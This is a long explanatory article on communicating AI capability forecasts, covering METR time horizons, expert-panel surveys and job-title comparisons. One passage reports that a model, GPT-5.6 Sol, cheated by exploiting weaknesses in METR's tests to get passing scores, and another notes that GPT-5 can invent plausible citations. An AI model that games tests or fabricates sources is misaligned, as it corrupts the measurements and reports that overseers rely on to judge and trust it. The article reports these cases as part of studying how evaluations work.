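# Explaining AI Capability Forecasts Through Familiar Comparisons

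## What an AI capability forecast says and who has to understand it

An AI capability forecast is a statement of what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, by when, with what probability and under what conditions. Researchers make these forecasts by surveying experts, running tournaments that reward accuracy, or extrapolating from past test results. The result is usually a test score, a growth rate or a set of probabilities for different dates. People who work with these figures read them easily, but many who have to act on them don't, such as a legislator with a bill on retraining, a civil servant planning budgets to 2032 or a reporter writing a 600-word article. People who pass a forecast on therefore tend to use a familiar comparison, which restates it in terms of something the reader already knows, such as a working day, a job title, a coin toss or the arrival of electricity.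 Whether the comparison helps depends first on what the original forecast contained, which is often more than the version people repeat.

### The parts of a forecast

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing AI survey panel when an AI model would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. The median superforecaster (a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments) gave the same chance by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. Success is measured on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored in a fixed way so that results from different systems are comparable. METR, a research organisation, maintains the benchmark and publishes the results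 in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each result is a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate.

The experts' answer comes apart into six pieces.

| Part | In the eight-hour forecast |
|---|---|
| Capability | Completing software tasks of eight or more human hours with 80% success |
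| Test | A reading of eight hours or more on METR's benchmark, at the 80% level |
| Date | 2030 or earlier |
| Probability | 50% |
| Conditions | No explicit "if"; the benchmark covers mainly self-contained software work |
| Forecaster | The median expert on the institute's panel, spring 2026 |

Without a test, nobody can tell later whose forecast was right. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a revision of one group's AI forecasts, defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That is easy to picture, but no company is likely to run the experiment, and the group's original model relied on time-horizon measurements to estimate when such an AI would arrive. Forecasts tied to a benchmark are easier to check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared predictions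 for five benchmarks with the results and found that the median forecast was mostly close. The panel behind the eight-hour forecast was less accurate about a difficult coding benchmark. Its median expert expected the best system to score 14% in 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that results exceeded most forecasters' near-term expectations.

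A test can also change what a probability means. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario of AI progress by 2030. The question was which of three scenarios panelists would pick, in 2030, as the closest match to the world around them. So 23% is the chance that "rapid" fits best of the three. The chance that everything in the "rapid" description comes true could be much lower. After readers objected to how the Forecasting Research Institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, first worded this, the institute revised both the post and the report.

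The eight-hour forecast has two percentages, which are easy to confuse. The 80% is how reliably the AI does the task, and the 50% is the forecaster's confidence in the date, which the forecaster thinks is as likely to be too early as too late. The institute's heading for the result keeps the 80% but drops the 50%, which makes an even bet look like a definite prediction. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) makes a similar criticism of an earlier summary from the institute, a blog post that lost nuance found in the full report. Good Judgment has an interest here, because it sells human forecasts and the summary was about AI beating human forecasters, but summaries often lose nuance in this way.

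A forecast's conditions are the part most easily dropped without anyone noticing. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* uses an election to explain the difference between ordinary and conditional questions. An ordinary question is whether a party will win, while a conditional one is how a win would change the chance of a stock market crash. Policymakers mostly need conditional forecasts, because their job is to choose which conditions to bring about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey on dangers, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel judged many risks under specified progress scenarios, which lets the institute partly separate out the risk that fast progress adds. The panel's median date for artificial general intelligence is also conditional on such a system arriving before 2100. A forecast with no condition, like the one for eight-hour tasks, averages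 over every way things might go, including a ban or a chip shortage.

Forecasts often circulate in a shorter form than this. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects 125 predictions from two public forecasting sites and reduces each to a claim, a percentage and a month. One entry puts "AI causes a massive catastrophe" at 39% but does not specify how many deaths or how much damage would count as massive. The page warns that its dates have limited precision, but a reader who wanted to restate the 39% in familiar terms would first have to find out how the forecast defined a massive catastrophe.

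### The panel, and why its groups gave 2030, 2028 and 2037

The institute calls its survey the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. It started in June 2025 and goes out about once a month to the same people. Murphy and colleagues count 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three rounds: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 people in AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts get roughly $167 a survey, superforecasters $83 and the public $8, with additional prizes for accuracy.

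Each group differs somewhat from what its name suggests. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of the experts invited and 28% of those who answered, while staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited and 8% of those who answered. The researchers reweighted the answers to correct for this, and the main results hardly changed. After weighting, the public sample matches the US population on traits such as age, income and party, but it consists largely of people who had already put serious effort into the institute's earlier studies and are probably more patient with a probability question than most voters. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 finding that superforecasters could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary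 forecasters could 60 days ahead. Most of them earned the title on geopolitical questions, and that record is weaker evidence of how well they can forecast a technology several years ahead.

The result involves two kinds of median. Each expert's own median is the date she thinks is as likely to be too early as too late. The institute then puts all the experts' dates in order and takes the middle one, which is 2030. This doesn't mean that the experts agree on 2030 or that any of them feels sure of it.

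An interval gives a low and a high value, with a stated chance that the truth lies between them. In the panel's forecast for AI at work, the median expert expects generative AI to assist 18% of US work hours in 2030, with a 25% chance that the figure is 9% or lower, a 25% chance that it is above 28%, and so a 50% chance that it falls in between. The experts also differ from one another. A quarter of them put their central estimate at 9% or less, and another quarter put it above 30%. These two ranges can look almost the same on the page, but the first measures an individual expert's uncertainty and the second measures disagreement among experts.

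The public's and the superforecasters' dates are nine years apart, probably because the groups disagree about what happens after 2026. This is an inference, since the Forecasting Research Institute's post gives no reasons for the dates. The same survey asked for the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any AI would reach by the end of 2026, and the groups gave similar answers. The medians were 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

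Extending the past growth rate into the future gives a baseline for judging the three groups' forecasts. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that time horizons at 50% success had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster from 2024, and METR says that the trend at 80% is very similar. A time horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026 that doubled every seven months would reach three hours in November 2026, six in June 2027, and eight around September 2027. All three groups gave later dates. This suggests that the superforecasters expect growth to slow a little, the experts expect it to slow a lot, and the public hardly believes in the trend or has never seen it.

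Over nine months, the superforecasters, who gave the earliest date, raised their rating of AI's likely impact on society by 0.39 points on a ten-level scale, compared with 0.20 for the experts and 0.07 for the public. Carelessness doesn't seem to fully explain the public's answers. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast well in other studies with those who had forecast badly, and neither group leaned consistently towards faster or slower progress, but they used answers to earlier questions, not this one.

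METR added a new model to its chart on May 8, before the survey closed. The model's horizon at 80% success was 3 hours and 6 minutes, already within the range of the median forecasts for the end of December. Anyone who quotes the 2030 date should also give the date of the survey.

### Where the raw statement loses a lay reader

Suppose a newspaper prints the full forecast that the median expert gives a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI will have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take humans eight or more hours. Most readers would misunderstand it or learn nothing from it, even though every word is accurate.

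The first difficulty is the unit. "Eight hours" refers to how long a skilled person would need for a task. METR's own page lists it as a misreading to think the AI can run unattended for that long, and the AI is typically several times faster than the person when it succeeds. Ironically, Kwa and colleagues proposed measuring in human hours because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear, so the unit was itself meant to make AI capability easier to understand.

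A reader who doesn't know that the figure was 1.5 hours in April 2026 can't tell whether eight hours is a routine increase or a leap. The estimates also depend on the tasks used to measure them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks, and the values changed somewhat, though mostly within the old margins of error.

Omitting "software tasks" distorts the forecast more than omitting any other condition. The benchmark consists mainly of programming, machine learning and security problems with clear instructions and a clear measure of success, and most jobs aren't like that. Without those two words, the sentence becomes a claim that AI will do a day of anybody's work by 2030, which no group on the panel was asked about in that question.

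### Five kinds of familiar comparison

A unit conversion restates a quantity in another unit, or as a multiple of something known, without changing its meaning. Murphy and colleagues do this when they describe AI's forecast 7% share of US electricity in 2030 as roughly seven times the current level. Converted the same way, the eight-hour forecast is for tasks a little over five times as long as those AI could manage in April 2026.

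A human comparison expresses capability as human working time, a job or a level of education. The same paper describes the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, as the kind a doctoral student might spend several days on.

A risk comparison sets a probability beside that of a known event. The experts' 50% by 2030 is the same as the chance of a coin landing heads. The 23% chance they gave "rapid" of being the best match is slightly less than the chance of drawing a heart from a shuffled pack of cards.

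In an analogy, the speaker claims that AI resembles an earlier technology or danger in its relations or causes, and draws further conclusions from the resemblance. An example is "AI is the new electricity, so every firm will end up depending on it."

A scenario describes one possible future as a dated sequence of events. An invented one might begin in March 2029, when a small software firm leaves an AI to fix its list of bugs overnight. By June, the firm has stopped hiring contractors. In the autumn, a bad fix takes its customers offline for two days.

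The most important distinction in practice is between a unit conversion and an analogy, because they fail in different ways. Anyone can check a conversion with a calculator: eight divided by 1.5 is 5.3, so a communicator who wrote "ten times" was wrong. Calculation can't settle whether AI is like electricity. Whoever makes that analogy has to say in which respect the two are alike, give grounds for thinking so, and show that the conclusion depends on that respect. The same words can be used as a measure or as an analogy. The institute's panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which gives electricity as its example of a "technology of the century". The experts gave that level a 35% chance on average. Here electricity only illustrates a size of impact. Someone who adds that AI will therefore spread as slowly as electricity did, or need the same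 sort of regulator, is making an analogy that the panel's 35% doesn't support.

Human comparisons can mislead because they look like unit conversions but add assumptions. Converting "eight hours" to "a day's work" is arithmetically correct, but "a day's work" suggests an employee who already knows the project, the colleagues and the customer. The benchmark's hours are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer who has just started.

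### Understanding, attitudes and decisions

Someone explaining a forecast may want readers to understand it, to feel differently about AI, or to make better decisions. People who write about AI risk often treat these as one goal because they assume that a reader who understands the forecast will worry more and then act sensibly.

The panel's answers give a reason to doubt that an earlier forecast would alarm the public. Superforecasters gave the earliest date for eight-hour tasks, and 69.8% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. The public gave the latest date by far, and 42.0% expected a positive effect. The groups differ in many other ways, so these results can't show what would happen if someone persuaded the public that 2030 was a better guess than 2037.

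A forecast affects decisions less directly than it affects understanding or attitudes. An official may have to choose whether to fund a two-year retraining course for junior programmers. She has understood the forecast if she can say that, for the median expert, half the probability lies after 2030. Her attitude has changed if she is now more or less anxious about those programmers. Whether she decides better also depends on things outside the forecast, such as what the AI will cost, how fast firms adopt it, and how much of a programmer's week consists of self-contained tasks with clear instructions. A frightening comparison might persuade her to fund the course even if she couldn't say what the experts predicted, while an exact one might inform her fully without helping her choose. The communicator has to pick the aim beforehand, because it determines what counts as success.

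Translating a forecast follows a fixed order. The writer first fills in all six parts of the statement, writing "not stated" where the source gives no information, because a comparison built on an incomplete forecast will have the same gaps. The writer then chooses a comparison for the part the reader can't interpret, since explaining hours takes a different kind of comparison from explaining percentages. The same passage states the uncertainty, so that readers see it before they accept the comparison as fact. Next, the writer checks the result against the original, using arithmetic for a conversion and an argument for an analogy. Finally, the writer tests it on people who resemble the intended readers, with questions that match the aim.

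## Expressing capability as human working time

The eight-hour forecast already contains a familiar comparison, because its unit is the time a person needs for a task. METR introduced that unit in March 2025, and claims that an AI "can do five hours of work" are usually based on METR's measurements. Converting an AI's test results into a number of hours takes several steps, and most misreadings come from overlooking one of them.

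### How METR arrives at a number of hours

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the current version of the paper that introduced the measure. Sixty-six are single steps in a programmer's work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97 come from a collection called HCAST and take between a minute and 30 hours. The last seven are machine-learning research problems, each set at eight hours. For example, a person takes three seconds to pick out the shell script from four file names, nine minutes to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and eight hours to make a program that tests trading strategies run about thirty times faster. Software scores the result of every task.

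METR then hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for its successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so it estimated their lengths.

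Next, the AI tried each task about eight times. Each attempt counted as a success or a failure. If a task was scored on a scale, such as how much faster a program ran, an attempt succeeded if its score reached a threshold that represented human performance.

For each AI, the researchers then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0% and 100%, to its successes and failures:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

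Here *p* is the chance that the AI succeeds and *t* is the human time for the task. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. Each AI has its own fitted values of *h* and β. On a task of length *h*, the fraction *t/h* is 1 and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. A larger β means success falls more sharply as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, doubling a task's length always reduces the AI's odds of success by the same factor, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

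Finally, the researchers read the horizons off the curve. The 50% horizon is *h*, and the 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%, or *h* divided by 4^(1/β).

### A worked example

In December 2025 METR added Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, to its chart, with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These figures come from the original set of tasks, which METR enlarged in January 2026, and newer models have since passed them. They are still a good example because two points are enough to recover the whole curve.

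The 50% horizon is 289 minutes, which is 10.7 times the 80% horizon of 27 minutes. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so β is ln 4 / ln 10.7, or about 0.585, and each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. The success rate for a task of t minutes is 1/(1 + (t/289)^β), which gives 71% for a one-hour task and 43% for an eight-hour task.

The calculation assumes that both horizons lie on one logistic curve, which is how METR fits them. It also uses only the central estimate, although METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Shifting the curve to each end of that interval, without changing its steepness, shows roughly how much the percentages could change.

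| Human time for the task | Success at the central estimate | At the low end of the interval | At the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 69% | 90% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 59% | 85% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 36% | 70% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 30% | 63% |

The 80% horizon is less reliable than the 50% one. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, explained in a January 2026 note on the method's limits that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so its top and bottom can't be fitted separately. An AI that gets better at very long tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon. In the paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was nearly eleven times shorter, and some of that gap may come from how the curve is fitted.

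The eight-hour forecast is for the 80% horizon, so the ratio affects how people hear it. An AI with an 80% horizon of eight hours would have a 50% horizon of 32 to 48 hours at the paper's ratio, and about 86 hours at Opus 4.5's. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for the next model in that line, Claude Opus 4.6. The best 80% horizon in April was still only an hour and a half, but someone who saw the 12-hour figure early that month could easily think that the forecast had come true before the panel made it.

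Saying that a model succeeds "half the time" on tasks of a given length can mislead, because it may succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR found this pattern in GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only with the mixed group.

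### How people misread the hours

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes people with opposite views using the same chart. Optimists cite it as evidence that machines will soon do most of what a skilled person can, and people worried about safety cite it as evidence that disaster is near. Chief executives have changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments. The chart measures neither how many jobs AI can displace nor the likelihood of an AI takeover. The Star also quotes a February 2026 article in MIT Technology Review that called the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) recommends that article as a particularly nuanced explanation of what a time horizon is and how people misunderstand it.

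Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. This is a misreading, because the doubling is in the length of task AI can complete at a fixed success rate. If Opus 4.5's horizon doubled and its curve kept the same steepness, its success rate would rise from 71% to 79% on one-hour tasks and from 43% to 53% on eight-hour tasks, which is a real improvement but not one that many people would call twice as good.

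Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes a model's score as the longest task the model can complete. This is less precise than the method described later on the same page. On the fitted curve, Opus 4.5 would complete more than 40% of eight-hour tasks, which are well beyond its time horizon, and fail more than 25% of one-hour tasks, which are well within it.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objects to the popular conclusion from these results that AI would be able to replace most workers within five years. It argues that the results have little bearing on that question and, if anything, count against the most aggressive forecasts.

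Kwa defines a time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Both he and METR's page distinguish this from the AI's own running time, which is usually much shorter, partly because an AI can write code in one go and has less to look up. "Serial" excludes work that a manager could split among many people. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

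Kwa also objects that people treat the figures as precise. He has "no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is three and a half hours or six and a half. The margin of error had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and it was growing as fewer tasks remained that models couldn't do. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's score, but Kwa still sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last. METR can't reliably measure a lead of a few minutes, even if a headline reports it as a new record.

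Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and visual computer use, though with less robust data for many of them. Kwa summarises the result as horizons for mathematics that are fairly similar to those for software, and horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where poor perception holds the models back. At that ratio, an AI with Opus 4.5's software horizon would manage screen tasks of only three to seven minutes. Kwa also puts the time horizon of another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Communicators can use both figures to show, in familiar terms, why they need to specify when a horizon applies to software tasks.

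Managers are most likely to make the last mistake on the list, assuming that an AI with a five-hour horizon can take over every task shorter than five hours. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, especially where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. Checking the AI's work also takes time. Suppose a programmer gives an AI a five-hour task that it completes half the time, and does the task herself when it fails. If she can check the result in one hour, she spends three and a half hours on average and saves an hour and a half. If checking takes three hours, she spends five and a half hours on average, half an hour more than she would without the AI. The horizon is the same in both cases, so she can't use it alone to predict whether the AI will save her time. Kwa says that estimating how much AI speeds up research requires measuring the time people spend prompting,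 waiting, checking and writing code by hand.

### Are the tasks too unlike real work?

In *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the AI publication Transformer, Witkin argues that METR's measure supports almost no conclusion about real work. Much of his evidence comes from METR's own paper. The tasks don't involve other autonomous agents, few penalize a single mistake, and the surroundings rarely change unless the AI changes them. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks of a minute or longer on 16 such "messiness" factors, and none of the models they tested succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the main result.

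METR hadn't commented on Witkin's arguments when Transformer published them, but its papers address most of them. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks, with no sign of progress levelling off on the messier half. METR also accepts that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work and that AI performance drops substantially when the work is scored as a whole instead of by an automatic test. This evidence supports the trend well but gives only weak support to any particular number of hours, which is what people usually repeat.

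Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers in training. He could identify 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks that METR used, and 11 of these had public solutions. METR's one partial check was to test models on a small set of non-public changes to its own code. Their success was consistent with how long outside contractors took to make the same changes, but the set is too small to show how much leaked answers raised scores on the main benchmark.

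In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the psychologist Gary Marcus questions human time as a measure of difficulty and objects to social media posts that extended a software result to everything people do. He grants that METR's paper never claimed this and calls its software tasks potentially very valuable. But developers can generate and check extra training material for programming more easily than for most subjects, so progress there may be unusually fast. METR replies that human time predicts success well in its own data. Across the original tasks, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in models' average success rate. METR mostly agrees with Marcus about other kinds of work. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, although it found similar exponential trends in the other fields it examined.

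### Whose hours are they?

Witkin's harshest criticism concerns the human timings. METR had 286 successful attempts for its longer tasks, or about three per task, and recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks. It paid people $50 to $100 an hour, with bonuses for success and for being the fastest. Since only one person per task could win the speed bonus, Witkin argues that most people earned more by working slowly. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

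Who did the work made the biggest difference. When METR timed people on changes to its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor 4 hours 49 minutes would take a maintainer between 16 and 58 minutes. The comparison rests on very few tasks, but it shows how much a time estimate depends on which human the writer has in mind. METR says its times probably overestimate how long an expert needs, because its contractors knew much less about each task than someone who does similar work every day.

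METR responds that errors in the timings affect the trend less than the estimate for any one model. Kwa reports that adding random errors to the human times barely changed the results, and that even an error that grew with task length would have little effect, because task lengths vary by a factor of roughly 10,000. Witkin replies that the errors could still flatten the curve if METR's contractors were especially slow on long tasks.

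If the timings are correct for one-second tasks and ten times too long for eight-hour tasks, with the error growing steadily in between, a doubling time of seven months would become about nine. Growth would be slower, as Witkin argues, but still fast. The error is more worrying if it is concentrated in the longest tasks, which have determined the recent results, as Kwa also acknowledges. His colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

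METR calculates its published margins of error by resampling tasks and attempts while keeping the human times fixed. The interval of roughly two to twenty hours for Opus 4.5 therefore does not reflect uncertainty in those times.

### Why 50%?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to both the 50% bar and the narrow range of tasks. A comment on the piece explains that the same success rate can be excellent or useless for different uses. A researcher who checks every result can discard the bad ones, so an AI that succeeds half the time is a great help. A company that sends the output straight to customers would need a success rate between 95% and 99.9%, depending on the business.

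METR publishes an 80% horizon alongside the 50% one, and finds that the two have grown at almost the same rate. A 99% horizon would be hard to measure. According to Kwa, it would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, and fewer than 1% of them could contain errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect AI would never reach 99%, and its measured horizon would be zero.

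A writer also can't get a dependable figure for higher reliability by extending the curve. For Opus 4.5 the formula gives a 98% horizon of about 22 seconds, but this mostly reflects the shape METR assumed for the curve and is very weak evidence of how reliable the model is on short tasks. METR expects, but has not measured, a similar trend for horizons at higher reliability. The 50% horizon is suitable for comparing models over time. The 80% horizon is the better of the two published figures for deciding whether to rely on an AI, although even 80% reliability may be far too low.

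### What METR can still measure

By early 2026 the strongest models had begun to solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. The method needs tasks that an AI fails as well as tasks that it completes, because without failures the estimate has no upper limit. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at around 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that METR's David Rein insisted his colleagues were serious when they called the measurement "extremely noisy". Choices in the analysis also began to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

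On 8 May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In June it published three estimates for the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ in how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated by exploiting a weakness in the test to get a passing score. The estimate is lower if those attempts count as failures and higher if they count as successes. Automatic checks flag suspicious attempts and several people review them to identify cheating, but someone still has to decide how to count those attempts when estimating the model's ability. That decision changed the estimate by a factor of more than twenty, so a newspaper that printed only one of the three figures would have misinformed its readers.

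METR's broader assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November 2026. It examines the abilities that matter for automating AI research, and the second half of its title describes them as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the claim that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That figure comes through two news outlets without a success rate or a margin of error, and a writer should get those from METR before using it.

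Models performed less impressively on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, although models had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are consistent with the longer time horizons, because most of the tasks used to measure those horizons have answers that a program can check.

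Companies' own records show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run its models. If agents succeed on fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, the 50% horizon on this work is probably no more than about three hours, less than a tenth of a working week.

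Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares internal records from OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's chart. The estimates of how long a task AI can complete with 80% success, measured in human working time, are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The comparison partly uses extrapolations from METR's chart, so it doesn't show that METR's measurements are wrong by those factors. The companies' tasks are also messier than METR's. But the internal figures are more informative about what AI can do in an office, and they improved quickly too, with OpenAI's success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripling in seven months.

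### Two ways to report one result

The limits of the Claude Opus 4.5 result are well known by now. A reporter could have misleadingly written, "Claude Opus 4.5 can now work for almost five hours without human help." That sentence presents the difficulty of a task as the AI's running time, and it omits the success rate, the kind of work and the margin of error.

A sound sentence has to be longer, as in "In December 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed about half the time on self-contained software tasks that take a skilled person new to the project around five hours, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from two to twenty hours."

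## Expressing capability as a job or a level of education

An accurate sentence about a time horizon takes about fifty words, and a headline has room for ten, so many writers leave out the hours and compare the AI to a person, such as an intern, a junior programmer or somebody with a doctorate. Readers can picture the AI's abilities at once, but most of that picture comes from their experience of humans. A writer who turned the eight-hour forecast into "by 2030, AI will be as good as a junior programmer" would extend a claim about one kind of task, measured on one benchmark, to everything a junior programmer does in a week, including finding out what the customer wants.

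### "PhD-level" and "a country of geniuses"

At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared talking to GPT-3 with talking to a high-school student, GPT-4 with a college student, and GPT-5 with a PhD-level expert in any subject. The comparison describes how a conversation feels but doesn't specify what a system would have to do to count as PhD-level, so nobody could show that GPT-5 had failed to reach that level.

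The phrase "PhD-level" is based on a much narrower measurement than it suggests. David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a test of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, in 2023. People who had a doctorate in the subject, or were studying for one, got about 65% of the questions right. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its model o1 had beaten experts with doctorates on part of this test. OpenAI cautioned in the same announcement that o1 wasn't more capable than a PhD in all respects, only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve.

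People earn a doctorate by finding an unanswered question, working on it for years and defending the result. A multiple-choice test measures very little of that. When OpenAI described GPT-5's contributions to science, it warned that the model can invent plausible citations and proofs, and can follow unproductive lines of reasoning if nobody corrects it. A supervisor would worry about a doctoral student who did either of those things regularly.

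"A country of geniuses in a datacenter" comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He defined his phrase in much more detail than Altman did. It describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and carries out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks by itself. The system runs as millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. "Country" refers to the number of copies and "geniuses" to the ability of each one. Amodei was describing a future system, so there was nothing to measure, and he gave no test for being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner.

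The essay also explains why such a system couldn't do everything at once. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes his remark that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", from a discussion of physical limits. An experiment on living cells still takes as long as the cells take to grow. Someone who knows only the phrase "a country of geniuses" could reasonably expect such a system to cure a disease in an afternoon.

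Amodei has also said that AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything" shortly after 2027. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake human workers* (2026) contrasts this with findings that AI still fails at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. The first is a forecast and the second measures existing systems, so they don't contradict each other. But Amodei doesn't specify which tasks "almost everything" covers, so people will be able to disagree in 2028 about whether he was right.

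### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI's "research intern" is a better test of job comparisons because the company set a date, published a definition and released data. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern' to carry out menial tasks* recounts that in October 2025 Altman called it plausible that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

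The restriction to well-defined tasks excludes a lot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions ambiguous goals among the practical bottlenecks in AI research, and somebody has to resolve the ambiguity before a task counts as well-defined. A supervisor usually does this for human interns too, so the job title fits this part of the definition reasonably well. It fits the difficulty of the tasks less well. Many people would expect an intern's work to be menial, and TechRadar's headline describes the tasks that way, but the definition includes work that would take a skilled researcher several days.

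Much of the evidence concerns how heavily OpenAI's staff use AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps, such as writing code, running it and fixing the errors. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they can replace. It should not be read as three extra researchers per person, because an agent that runs for eight hours and produces nothing useful still counts as a full workday.

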